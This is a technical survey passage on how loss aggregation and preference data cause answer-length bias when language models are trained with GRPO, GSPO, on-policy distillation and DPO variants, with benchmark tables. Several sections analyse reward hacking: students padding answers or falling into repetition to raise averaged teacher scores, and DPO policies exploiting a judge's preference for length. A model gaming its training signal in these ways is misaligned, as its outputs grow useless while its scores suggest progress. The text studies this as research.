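Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The researchers saw the same difference with a 3-billion-parameter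 Llama model that had extra pretraining on mathematics.

These comparisons changed the length divisor and the standard deviation together, so they do not isolate the effect of averaging. But wrong answers shrank the most, as expected from the length argument. The team also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, so the correction is at least compatible with strong results.

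The bias should be strongest when training uses only right answers or only wrong ones, since nothing then cancels it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared these two kinds of training, then repeated the comparison with the unbiased variant to rule out length bias as the reason for the difference in performance. The performance trends stayed the same, so at least some conclusions drawn from GRPO hold without the bias.

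### Balancing right and wrong answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to DAPO's rule for another reason. If half the answers in a group are right and the wrong ones are twice as long, the wrong answers contain two thirds of the tokens and have twice as much total weight in the update as the right ones. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling and treat it as a bias.

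The exact gradient has the same property, because it also sums over every token. Coupling therefore doesn't make the direction of the average update wrong, but it could still make training less stable. In the DPPO tests, a few large updates on answers with negative advantages caused the instability, and coupling gives such answers more weight when they are long.

Balanced aggregation averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. This amounts to dividing each token's loss by the average length of the answers in its set. If right answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,000, the weights per token are 0.002 and −0.001, and the two sets have equal total weight. The rule brings back part of GRPO's bias, because the penalty per token halves if the average length of the wrong answers doubles.

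Huang and colleagues compared the rules on two mathematics datasets, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 answers per problem and 500 training steps. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six reasoning and programming benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

| Model and training data | GRPO rule | DAPO rule | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
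| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The best scores differ little. At the last step, balanced aggregation leads in three of the four settings, and the DAPO rule has fallen furthest from its best score in all four. Huang and colleagues explain the results through answer lengths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers vary a lot in length, so giving each answer equal weight hurts its results more. Qwen3-1.7B has a larger difference in length between right and wrong answers, so coupling hurts its results more.

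They also observed that the loss stayed well above zero under the DAPO rule but near zero under the other two. This is weaker evidence of a harmful bias, because the DAPO loss can be above zero even when the gradient points in exactly the right direction. For example, with eight right answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, the loss is 0.33 before any update, only because the wrong answers contain more tokens.

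### Why GSPO shortens answers

GSPO has the same length bias, even though its objective has a single term for each answer. The importance ratio in that term contains a *T*-th root, and differentiating it puts a factor of 1/*T* in front of the sum over tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias does more damage in GSPO than in GRPO.

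In GRPO, right and wrong answers roughly balance, so the preference for short right answers and the preference for long wrong ones partly offset each other. GSPO clips whole answers, so it drops many more tokens. Its clipping range is also usually wider above 1 than below. In these experiments, wrong answers were clipped once their ratio fell more than 0.002 below 1, and right answers once it rose more than 0.0025 above 1. More wrong answers than right ones are therefore clipped, and the preference for short right answers is the stronger of the two.

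This effect appeared in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, whose answers grew longer under GRPO but collapsed in length under GSPO with the same data and settings. Length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO) corrects this by multiplying each answer's term by the answer's length, which cancels the 1/*T* in the gradient. The next table compares GSPO and LUSPO on two text-only models. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and over AIME 2024 and 2025 for the larger one.

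| Model | Tokens per answer, GSPO | Tokens per answer, LUSPO | Score, GSPO | Score, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

Answers became longer even though the reward included a penalty of up to 0.3 for approaching the length limit. On six benchmarks with images, the vision-language model averaged 45.6 with LUSPO, 44.0 with GRPO and 43.6 with GSPO. GSPO was therefore only 0.4 points below GRPO despite the collapse in answer length.

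The training data can outweigh the bias. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added mathematics problems that need longer reasoning, the vision-language model's answers became longer under GSPO too. LUSPO still produced longer answers than GSPO, and a higher average score (45.9 compared with 43.6).

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO remove the same factor of 1/*T*, yet Dr. GRPO shortened answers and LUSPO lengthened them. The balance between right and wrong answers can explain both results. Under GRPO, the excess length was mainly in wrong answers, while under GSPO, right answers dominated the update and shortened the output. An aggregation rule's effect on length is therefore not fixed, and developers cannot predict it without checking which answers still contribute to the update after clipping.

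### Longer answers with and without better accuracy

An increase in average answer length does not by itself show whether the extra length is useful. In the LUSPO experiments, longer answers came with higher accuracy, but in the Dr. GRPO experiments, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. Even when length and accuracy rise together, it is hard to tell whether the longer answers caused the gain, because a model that learns to solve harder problems will also write longer solutions.

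DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two models on 500 mathematics problems. The average right answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. If the length bias were the only cause, right answers should have become shorter. Part of their growth may come from harder problems, since the trained model solved many that the base model had got wrong.

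The researchers also tested whether self-reflection, such as rechecking a step, made the longer answers better. For each problem on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, they sampled 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

GRPO's long wrong answers fit the definition of specification gaming, but they are a mild case. The update raises the advantage divided by length, and lengthening a wrong answer brings its negative value closer to zero. The extra length does not raise the checker's score, and accuracy did not fall in these tests, so the main harm is wasted computation.

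### Scores for every token in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation appears to avoid the mismatch between answers and tokens altogether. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token in it. The token's score is

$$a_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. This is the K1 estimator with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the reference policy. A token scores above zero if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. No program checks the final answer.

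Developers still have to decide which scores count toward each token's update. As with the KL penalty, the exact gradient weights each token by the sum of its own score and all later ones. Whatever the text so far, the next token's expected score is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Each additional token is therefore expected to lower the sum or leave it unchanged, so summing favors stopping early as long as the two models differ. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize the sum for this length bias and for its noise, and note that common practice is to use only the token's own score.

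Averaging the scores over an answer favors padding a bad answer with filler. Suppose the student's answer has gone wrong and its first 200 tokens have a total score of −20. The student can stop there or add 1,800 filler tokens, such as a repeated sentence, to which both models assign high probability and which score −0.001 each. The filler raises the average score from −0.1 to about −0.011, although it lowers the total to −21.8.

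| | Stop at 200 tokens | Continue to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | −20 | −21.8 |
| Average score | −0.1 | −0.011 |

Padding makes the sum slightly worse but the average about nine times better. Averaging also rewards stopping after a good opening. If 20 opening tokens average +0.1 and the next 480 would average −0.05, stopping early keeps the average at +0.1, while finishing the answer lowers it to −0.044.

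With the immediate term alone, each filler token receives only its own −0.001, so the update barely changes its probability. Whether the answer stops at a given point depends on the EOS token's score there. Padding earns no reward, but a token is also not penalized for leading into a long stretch of text to which the models assign different probabilities.

As a compromise, Xie and colleagues add the average of all later scores to each token's own score. They report that this discourages both very short and very long answers. Their method also limits how negative a single score can be by mixing the teacher's probabilities with the student's. With 10% weight on the teacher, no token can score below −0.105. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 50.4% of AIME 2024 problems with this method and 24.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation. The main ablations test the limit on scores and the reuse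 of samples, so they do not show how much averaging the later scores contributed.

### Does the update reward padding?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, argue that students learn to exploit the average over tokens. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO. The student's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed because the cut-off answers contained no valid result, yet the average score kept rising. In another run, with a base model as the student and a smaller teacher, the student wrote extremely short answers that scored well but didn't solve the problems. Wang and colleagues think the answers grew long because extra tokens diluted a bad score, and became short because the student kept a good opening and stopped there.

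The score that rose was a logged average. The update that Wang and colleagues describe does not use this average as a reward, so the rise only resembles specification gaming. The update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by that token's own score, then averages over tokens. Adding filler doesn't change the scores of earlier tokens, and each filler token gets only its own score, so no token gets credit for raising the average. The update would reward padding if it gave every token the answer's average score, as GRPO gives every token the answer's advantage.

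Averaging within each answer would leave a smaller effect. An EOS token in a 200-token answer would have ten times the weight of a filler token in a 2,000-token answer. The extra weight strengthens the teacher's penalty or reward for stopping at that point, so it doesn't favor longer answers in general.

Wang and colleagues tested two remedies that stabilized training without preventing dilution, which also suggests that dilution is not the cause. One clips each token's score to a fixed range, and the other compresses each score *a* to sign(*a*) log(1 + |*a*|). If the −20 comes from four tokens with a score of −5 each, compression changes the total to −7.2, which still averages −0.036 over 200 tokens and −0.0036 over 2,000.

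| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Clipping | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for the base student, which scored 4.5 before training. Limiting extreme per-token scores helped, so a few very large penalties on single tokens may have caused the failures. When such a penalty makes a sampled token much less likely, the lost probability moves to tokens the student did not sample, which may be no better.

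The logged average can also rise without any exploitation. Once text repeats itself, both models predict the next token almost perfectly, so its score is close to zero. A student that falls into repetition for any reason will therefore raise its average.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, give stronger evidence of reward hacking. They used a Qwen3-4B teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% contained severe repetition, although the teacher almost never wrote this way. Before training, the student's overlong, repetitive answers already had the highest average teacher scores. With another teacher and student, correct and shorter answers scored highest, and training succeeded.

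The ranking again uses the average, so long answers could rank first through dilution alone. But the update can also reinforce repetition directly. If the teacher is even more certain than the student that a repeated phrase will continue, the tokens that continue it get positive scores. Accuracy in the collapsed run rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so runaway length does not always leave a student worse at the task than when it started.

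### When student and teacher end answers differently

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied the same pair of models and found a cause that doesn't depend on exploiting the average. The base student ends its text with an end-of-document token, while the post-trained teacher, which has learned to hold conversations, ends with an end-of-message token. The teacher scores the two tokens separately, so it penalizes the student for stopping even where the teacher would stop too.

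If the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives that token one in a million, the token scores log(0.000001/0.8) = −13.6. The student could avoid this penalty by using the teacher's preferred end token, which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9, but the student gives it only about 10⁻¹¹. The student will practically never sample that token in the 12,800 answers of a training run, so it cannot learn from the token's good score. During training, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero, and answers grew to the length limit.

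The added text was useless. In one example, the student gave the right answer after 1,094 tokens and then wrote another 7,098, repeating its "Final Answer" block 704 times. In another, 94% of the text came after the right answer. Such additions alone can lower measured accuracy, because some graders check only the last 300 characters for the result.

Yang and colleagues tested four fixes:

| Fix | What it changes | Result |
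|---|---|---|
| Shared stopping set | The generating program stops at either end token | Length grew almost as before |
| Teacher-side mapping | The teacher's probabilities for all end tokens count toward the student's token | Length stayed near the teacher's |
| One stopping action | Both models' end tokens count together, and the score compares the totals | Length stayed near the teacher's |
| Single end token | As in teacher-side mapping, and the student can no longer sample the other end tokens | Length stayed near the teacher's |

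The shared stopping set fails because the student never samples the teacher's end token and still gets the penalty on its own end token. The other three changes correct the score. In the example, the student's decision to stop would score log(0.9/0.8) = +0.12 instead of −13.6. These three corrections had the same effect, while the shared stopping set, a change to the program, had none. This is good evidence that the scores on the end tokens caused most of the growth in this pair.

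Treating all end tokens as one stopping action also substantially shortened answers in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The configuration files for both Gemma models list the same end tokens, but the student tends to use one and the teacher another, so comparing the files would not have revealed the problem. Shorter answers did not consistently improve mathematics scores. Grouping end tokens is safe only where they have the same function. In a model that uses tools, for example, one token may end a message while another hands control to a tool.

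The training signal causes this failure, so it is more than noise. The score treats two ways of stopping as different actions, and the updates steadily train the student out of the only one it has learned. The average token score can improve while the answers get worse, even though the student has not learned a strategy for scoring well.

### Length growth that the end tokens do not explain

After the repair, answers in the Llama and Gemma runs still grew at first and then became shorter, and Llama's stayed much longer than the teacher's. Yang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. At any point in an answer, the exact gradient pushes up the probability of stopping more than the immediate term does, because continuing leads to further disagreement with the teacher and stopping does not. The immediate term leaves out a push on the EOS token's logit, the number that the model converts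 into a probability, equal to the probability of stopping times the expected later divergence. If the student stops with probability 0.1 and the expected later divergence is 5, the missing push is 0.5. It shrinks to zero as the student comes to match the teacher, which is consistent with the growth being temporary.

The end-token mismatch also poorly explains the failures that Wang and colleagues saw. The student whose answers became too long was already post-trained, so it probably used the same end token as its teacher. A mismatch would be expected to make a base model's answers too long, but the student that was a base model gave answers that became too short.

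Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse by excluding answers that hit the length limit from the updates, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Excluding these answers would not remove a penalty on the student's end token, so the improvement suggests that learning from them worsened the collapse. Their other remedy, supervised fine-tuning before distillation, fits both explanations because it can give the student better answers to start from and teach it the teacher's end token.

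Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from several stages of training. They used the final version as the teacher and earlier versions as students. Students from the middle of training and from supervised fine-tuning already used the teacher's end token, and their answer lengths stayed stable with or without the repair. The pretrained student assigned a higher probability to a different end token, but the teacher's was still likely enough to be sampled, and ordinary distillation trained the student to switch to it. Its answers still grew again late in training, until almost all reached the length limit. The same happened more gradually when the score treated both tokens as one stopping action. Yang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

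## Length in direct preference optimization

DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers and never scores what the model writes, so the model cannot learn by trial and error that long answers score well, as a PPO policy can. DPO-trained models still tend to write longer answers than before training, often longer than the ones they learned from. Some researchers attribute this to the loss, which adds up one log-ratio per token and so has more terms for long answers. Others attribute it to the data, in which the preferred answers are slightly longer on average.

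### What the sum over tokens can do

With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 0.02 at every token, a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2, and a 300-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.6. The gap of 0.4 gives the longer answer a 60% predicted probability of being preferred, although its tokens are no better than the shorter answer's.

When the log-ratios are negative, the same sum gives longer answers lower rewards. At −0.02 per token, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.6. The usual sign of the log-ratio depends on which model wrote the text. The average log-ratio at a token is a KL divergence for text from the trained policy, so it cannot be negative, while for text from the reference policy it is the negative of a KL divergence and cannot be positive. Implicit rewards therefore tend to rise with length on the trained policy's own answers and fall with length on the reference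 policy's. Researchers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes the training pairs resemble the reference policy's text.

In theory, the sum of log-ratios has no length bias. In the token-level derivation of DPO, the log-ratios of a perfectly trained model add up to the answer's reward minus a constant for the prompt. Two equally good answers to the same prompt therefore have the same total, and the longer one has smaller log-ratios on average. A bias can still arise during training if the model shifts the log-ratios of all tokens together, which may be easier than learning which tokens matter. At the start of training, the gradient towards such a shift is proportional to the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, so it is zero if their average lengths are equal.

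Real log-ratios also vary widely between tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model after DPO. Most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in an answer was typically around −10, which is enough to cancel 500 tokens at +0.02.

### Answers twice as long as the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) made the first study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with human labels: HH, a set of dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data,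 and a smaller β made them longer.

A gap of four tokens seems too small to explain a doubling, but it can be enough. Suppose each extra token raises an answer's reward by a small amount *s*, and answer lengths have a variance of *v*. The preferred answers will then be about *sv* tokens longer than the rejected ones. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer of length *L* by exp(*sL*/β), which raises the average length by about *sv*/β. This gives

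$$\text{growth in length} \approx \frac{\text{average preferred length} - \text{average rejected length}}{\beta}$$

For HH, the formula predicts 8 extra tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05, the last of which would double the length. For TL;DR, it predicts 27 at β = 0.1 and 54 at β = 0.05. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the reference policy wrote the pairs, that lengths are normally distributed and that training reaches the optimum. But the formula predicts longer answers without assuming a flaw in the loss, and it fits the finding that answers grow as β falls. The underlying preference for longer answers is tiny. On HH, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival would win only about 52% of comparisons.

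Reward models that give each answer a single score also amplify small preferences. In the PPO experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the data only mildly favored long answers, yet the policies' answers became substantially longer. Answers can therefore grow this way even when the reward is not a sum over tokens.

Park and colleagues also tested whether length was a by-product of moving away from the reference policy. Across their runs, answer length and KL divergence were only weakly related. Some models had diverged much further than others with equally long answers, and the models that had diverged further won more comparisons.

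Length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers from the trained policy, but had little or no correlation with it on answers from the dataset. Park and colleagues concluded that the implicit reward fails outside its training data and that the policy exploits this, much as a PPO policy exploits a reward model.

This conclusion is hard to establish from the correlation, because the implicit reward is calculated from the policy itself. Log-ratios average above zero on the policy's own text, so their sum grows with length even if training has not changed how long the answers are. If training has made long answers more likely, they have higher log-ratios by definition, whatever the reason for the change.

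### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues subtracted α for every token from the reward and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

Here *y*_w is the preferred answer, *y*_l the rejected one and |*y*| the number of tokens. The penalty has a plus sign because it works by changing how much the model learns from each pair. Suppose α = 0.01 and the answers have 300 and 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 whichever answer is preferred. With the extra term, the weight is 0.12 if the longer answer is preferred and 0.88 if the shorter one is.

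The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. Park and colleagues also reported that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the penalized models had win rates up to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR than ordinary DPO models with answers of the same length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that these comparisons are between runs with different values of β. The penalized models also had a weaker KL constraint, which could account for part of the gain.

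A longer run on HH kept β fixed at 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the answers and reached its best win rate. After that, length and divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the divergence and almost half the length. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

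Lamparth and colleagues, whose own GRPO experiment linked a length penalty to overconfidence and lower accuracy, reanalyzed the results in 2026. In 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the model's own answers. Some correlation would remain even if the penalty had removed the bias, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens that grows with length on any policy's own text.

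On TL;DR with β = 0.05, the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% at one strength and 44% at the other. Park and colleagues described the changes as not statistically significant, but the drop is about 2.5 standard errors with 256 answers per setting. Each setting had only one training run, and the judge may have preferred longer summaries. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where the penalty shortened answers without improving the length-controlled win rate.

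### Equal numbers of tokens from each answer

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of DPO's length bias to its loss. They argue that the sum overestimates the reward of a long preferred answer, so pairs in which the longer answer was preferred contribute too much to the update. DPO's weighting partly counteracts this, because a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets less weight. At 0.02 per token, a pair of answers with 300 and 100 tokens has a weight of 0.40 if the longer one was preferred and 0.60 if the shorter one was.

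The imbalance is clearer in the number of tokens. If a 300-token answer beats a 100-token one, the update raises the probabilities of 300 tokens and lowers those of 100. If the shorter answer wins, the counts are reversed.

Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter answer has, and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the first example, both answers then have an implicit reward of 0.2. On average, this is the same as multiplying each answer's mean log-ratio by the length of the shorter answer. SamPO is therefore a form of length normalization with some sampling noise.

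To test the effect of the sum, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In one, the preferred answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set, which gave these average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
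| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Before training, the model scored 49.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When the shorter answer always won, DPO's score fell from 37.2 to 6.0, but SamPO's was still 33.9. Both methods used the same data, so the sum must have contributed to DPO's drop. One likely reason is that the update pushed down far more tokens than it pushed up, and a log-probability can fall without limit. But these scores measure accuracy, so they do not show that the sum makes answers longer.

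The next comparison, which used all of UltraFeedback, did measure length. Its win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. Averaging multiplies each answer's mean log-ratio by the average length of the two answers in the pair. The last two rows cover methods explained below.

| | Tokens, Tulu 2 13B | Win rate, Tulu 2 13B | Tokens, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Win rate, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
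| Before training | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| Length penalty | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |
| Averaging | 283 | 14.5 | | |
| Token-level DPO | 290 | 11.5 | 408 | 24.6 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |

DPO lengthened Tulu's answers by 42% but left Llama's unchanged, with the same loss and dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stable length to its earlier training, which included RLHF and DPO. SamPO had the best win rate on both models. Human annotators accepted 78% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers after SamPO and 72% after DPO.

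Results on the smaller Pythia model were less consistent. On HH, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's 250, and SamPO beat the starting model more often than DPO did (83% compared with 74%). On TL;DR, SamPO also won more often, but its summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens compared with 54).

Lamparth and colleagues object that these experiments do not separate the effect of better content from the effect of shorter answers. Length-controlled win rates do not fully solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only the answer length they asked for.

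*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also equalizes the token counts, but it does so by cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, so a pair with 300 and 100 tokens becomes two texts of 100 tokens. Unlike SamPO, which can draw tokens from anywhere in the longer answer, truncation always keeps the beginning. The paper's reason is that a model generates text from left to right, so everything that follows depends on the first tokens, yet ordinary DPO gives them no extra weight. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that preferences depend heavily on an answer's opening.

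Truncating the longer answer discards any error or useful detail in the part that is cut. It also doesn't remove a preference for length from the data. If the code keeps the shorter answer's EOS token, the pair still compares stopping at token 100, where the shorter answer ends, with continuing. When the longer answer won, the update discourages stopping there.

### Controlling the divergence at each token

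Token-level DPO (TDPO) uses every token of both answers but adds a separate control on divergence. Zeng and colleagues had noticed that under DPO, the divergence from the reference policy grows faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. At each position, they calculate the forward KL divergence over all possible next tokens. They add up these values to get *D*_w for the preferred answer and *D*_l for the rejected one. With *u* for DPO's difference in implicit rewards, the loss is

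$$-\log\sigma\big(u-\alpha\beta(D_l-D_w)\big)$$

where α sets the strength of the control. In the first version of the method, the update could reduce the loss by increasing *D*_w. The second version treats *D*_w as a fixed number, so the update limits divergence on rejected answers without encouraging it on preferred ones.

On HH, the second version reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its answers were more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. On film reviews, it achieved a higher sentiment reward than DPO at the same divergence. These tests concern the balance between reward, divergence and variety, not length.

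The control can still affect length, because *D*_w and *D*_l are sums over tokens. If the divergence is 0.02 per token, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the extra term is 0.001 × (|*y*_w| − |*y*_l|). The term then weights pairs as Park and colleagues' penalty does, but at a tenth of the strength in the earlier example. Tulu's answers were shorter with TDPO than with DPO, but TDPO raised the model's win rate by only 1.5 points. The answers may have stayed short mainly because TDPO changed the model less.

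### Dividing by length

Dividing each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens gives the 100-token and 300-token answers in the first example the same value, 0.02. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also drops the reference policy. Its reward is β times the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin.

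Normalization removes the advantage of having more terms, but it also violates the first condition for whole-answer and token-level rewards to be equivalent, which is that the terms are summed. Researchers disagree about whether this matters in practice.

Im and colleagues provide supporting evidence. Their method, N-DPO, combines length normalization with a penalty that keeps the total normalized probability of the two answers close to its original value. DPO often makes both answers less likely and shifts the lost probability to texts outside the data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

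| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Change in test score, DPO | Change in test score, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.58 | +0.72 |

N-DPO did better on every measure, but normalization accounts for only part of the improvement. Im and colleagues also trained with normalization alone and found that adding the penalty improved the AlpacaEval results. The penalty particularly raised the scores of Llama's lowest-scoring tokens, which accounted for much of the lost probability.

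Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that normalization did harm. Their method, AttentionPO, prompts the model to judge which of two answers is better, then weights each token's log-ratio by the model's attention to that token when it gives the verdict. The weights add up to 1, so the method multiplies the weighted sum by the answer's length to keep the same scale as DPO.

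In one test, they turned the sum into a weighted average by leaving out this multiplication. They raised β from 0.005 to 2, which keeps the overall strength about the same for a 400-token answer. The results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a language model judged the answers on every benchmark.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
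| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| SimPO | 56.8 | 47.7 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, normalized | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

Normalization lowered three of the four scores and slightly raised the fourth, which controls for length. Huang and colleagues suggest that a normalized objective maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total reward. The same pattern could also arise if the normalized model wrote shorter answers and the judge preferred longer ones.

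SimPO, which also normalizes by length, beat DPO on three of the four measures in the table. It did so again when Huang and colleagues started from a less thoroughly trained version of the model. The length penalty scored below DPO on all four measures with that starting model but above DPO on all four with the instruction-tuned one. The starting model and data thus seem to matter as much as the method of controlling length.

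SimPO can also shorten answers too much. Lu and colleagues found that its answers on HH averaged 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred answer in the data promised to provide some links, while SimPO's was only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's in 79% of comparisons, so the win rate did not reflect the problem. On TL;DR, where omissions are easier to spot, SimPO's answers won only 33% of comparisons. In the UltraFeedback comparison, however, SimPO made Tulu's answers 28% longer. SimPO differs from DPO in other ways besides normalization, so neither result isolates the effect of dividing by length.

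*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more specific failure, in which normalization teaches a model to end poor answers early instead of learning what made them poor. Tokens late in an answer are often easier to predict because more text precedes them. To illustrate the incentive, suppose the first 100 tokens of a poor answer have an average log-probability of −1.0 and the next 200 an average of −0.4.

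| | Stop at 100 tokens | Continue to 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −100 | −180 |
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Training lowers the score of poor answers. When the score is averaged over tokens, a shorter version of a poor answer already scores lower, so the model can satisfy the objective by ending the answer early, without improving its content. A summed score is lower for the longer version. GRPO's division by length, by contrast, favors long wrong answers, because it divides a fixed negative advantage and so penalizes each token of a longer answer less.

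DPO and SimPO train on fixed answers, so a model cannot directly lower the loss by stopping early. It could learn to stop early only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of tokens in those answers. For example, when an update makes the continuation of a poor answer less likely, some of the lost probability can go to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. *REFA* therefore controls the probability of that token directly.

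### How much each cause explains

The best estimate comes from the Tulu 2 model, where DPO lengthened answers by 110 tokens, SamPO by 77 and averaging by 21. Correcting for unequal numbers of tokens therefore removed 30% of the growth with SamPO and 81% with averaging. Both methods compare the same mean log-ratios, so their different results must come from sampling noise and scale. SamPO multiplies the means by the length of the shorter answer rather than the average length of the pair. This acts much like a lower β, which lets the policy move further from the reference.

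The remaining growth most likely comes from the data. In UltraFeedback, preferred answers average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, a much larger gap than in HH or TL;DR. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy would predict more than 300 extra tokens. None of the models came close to this, so the formula's assumptions do not hold here, but the length gap in the data is clearly large enough to explain the growth.

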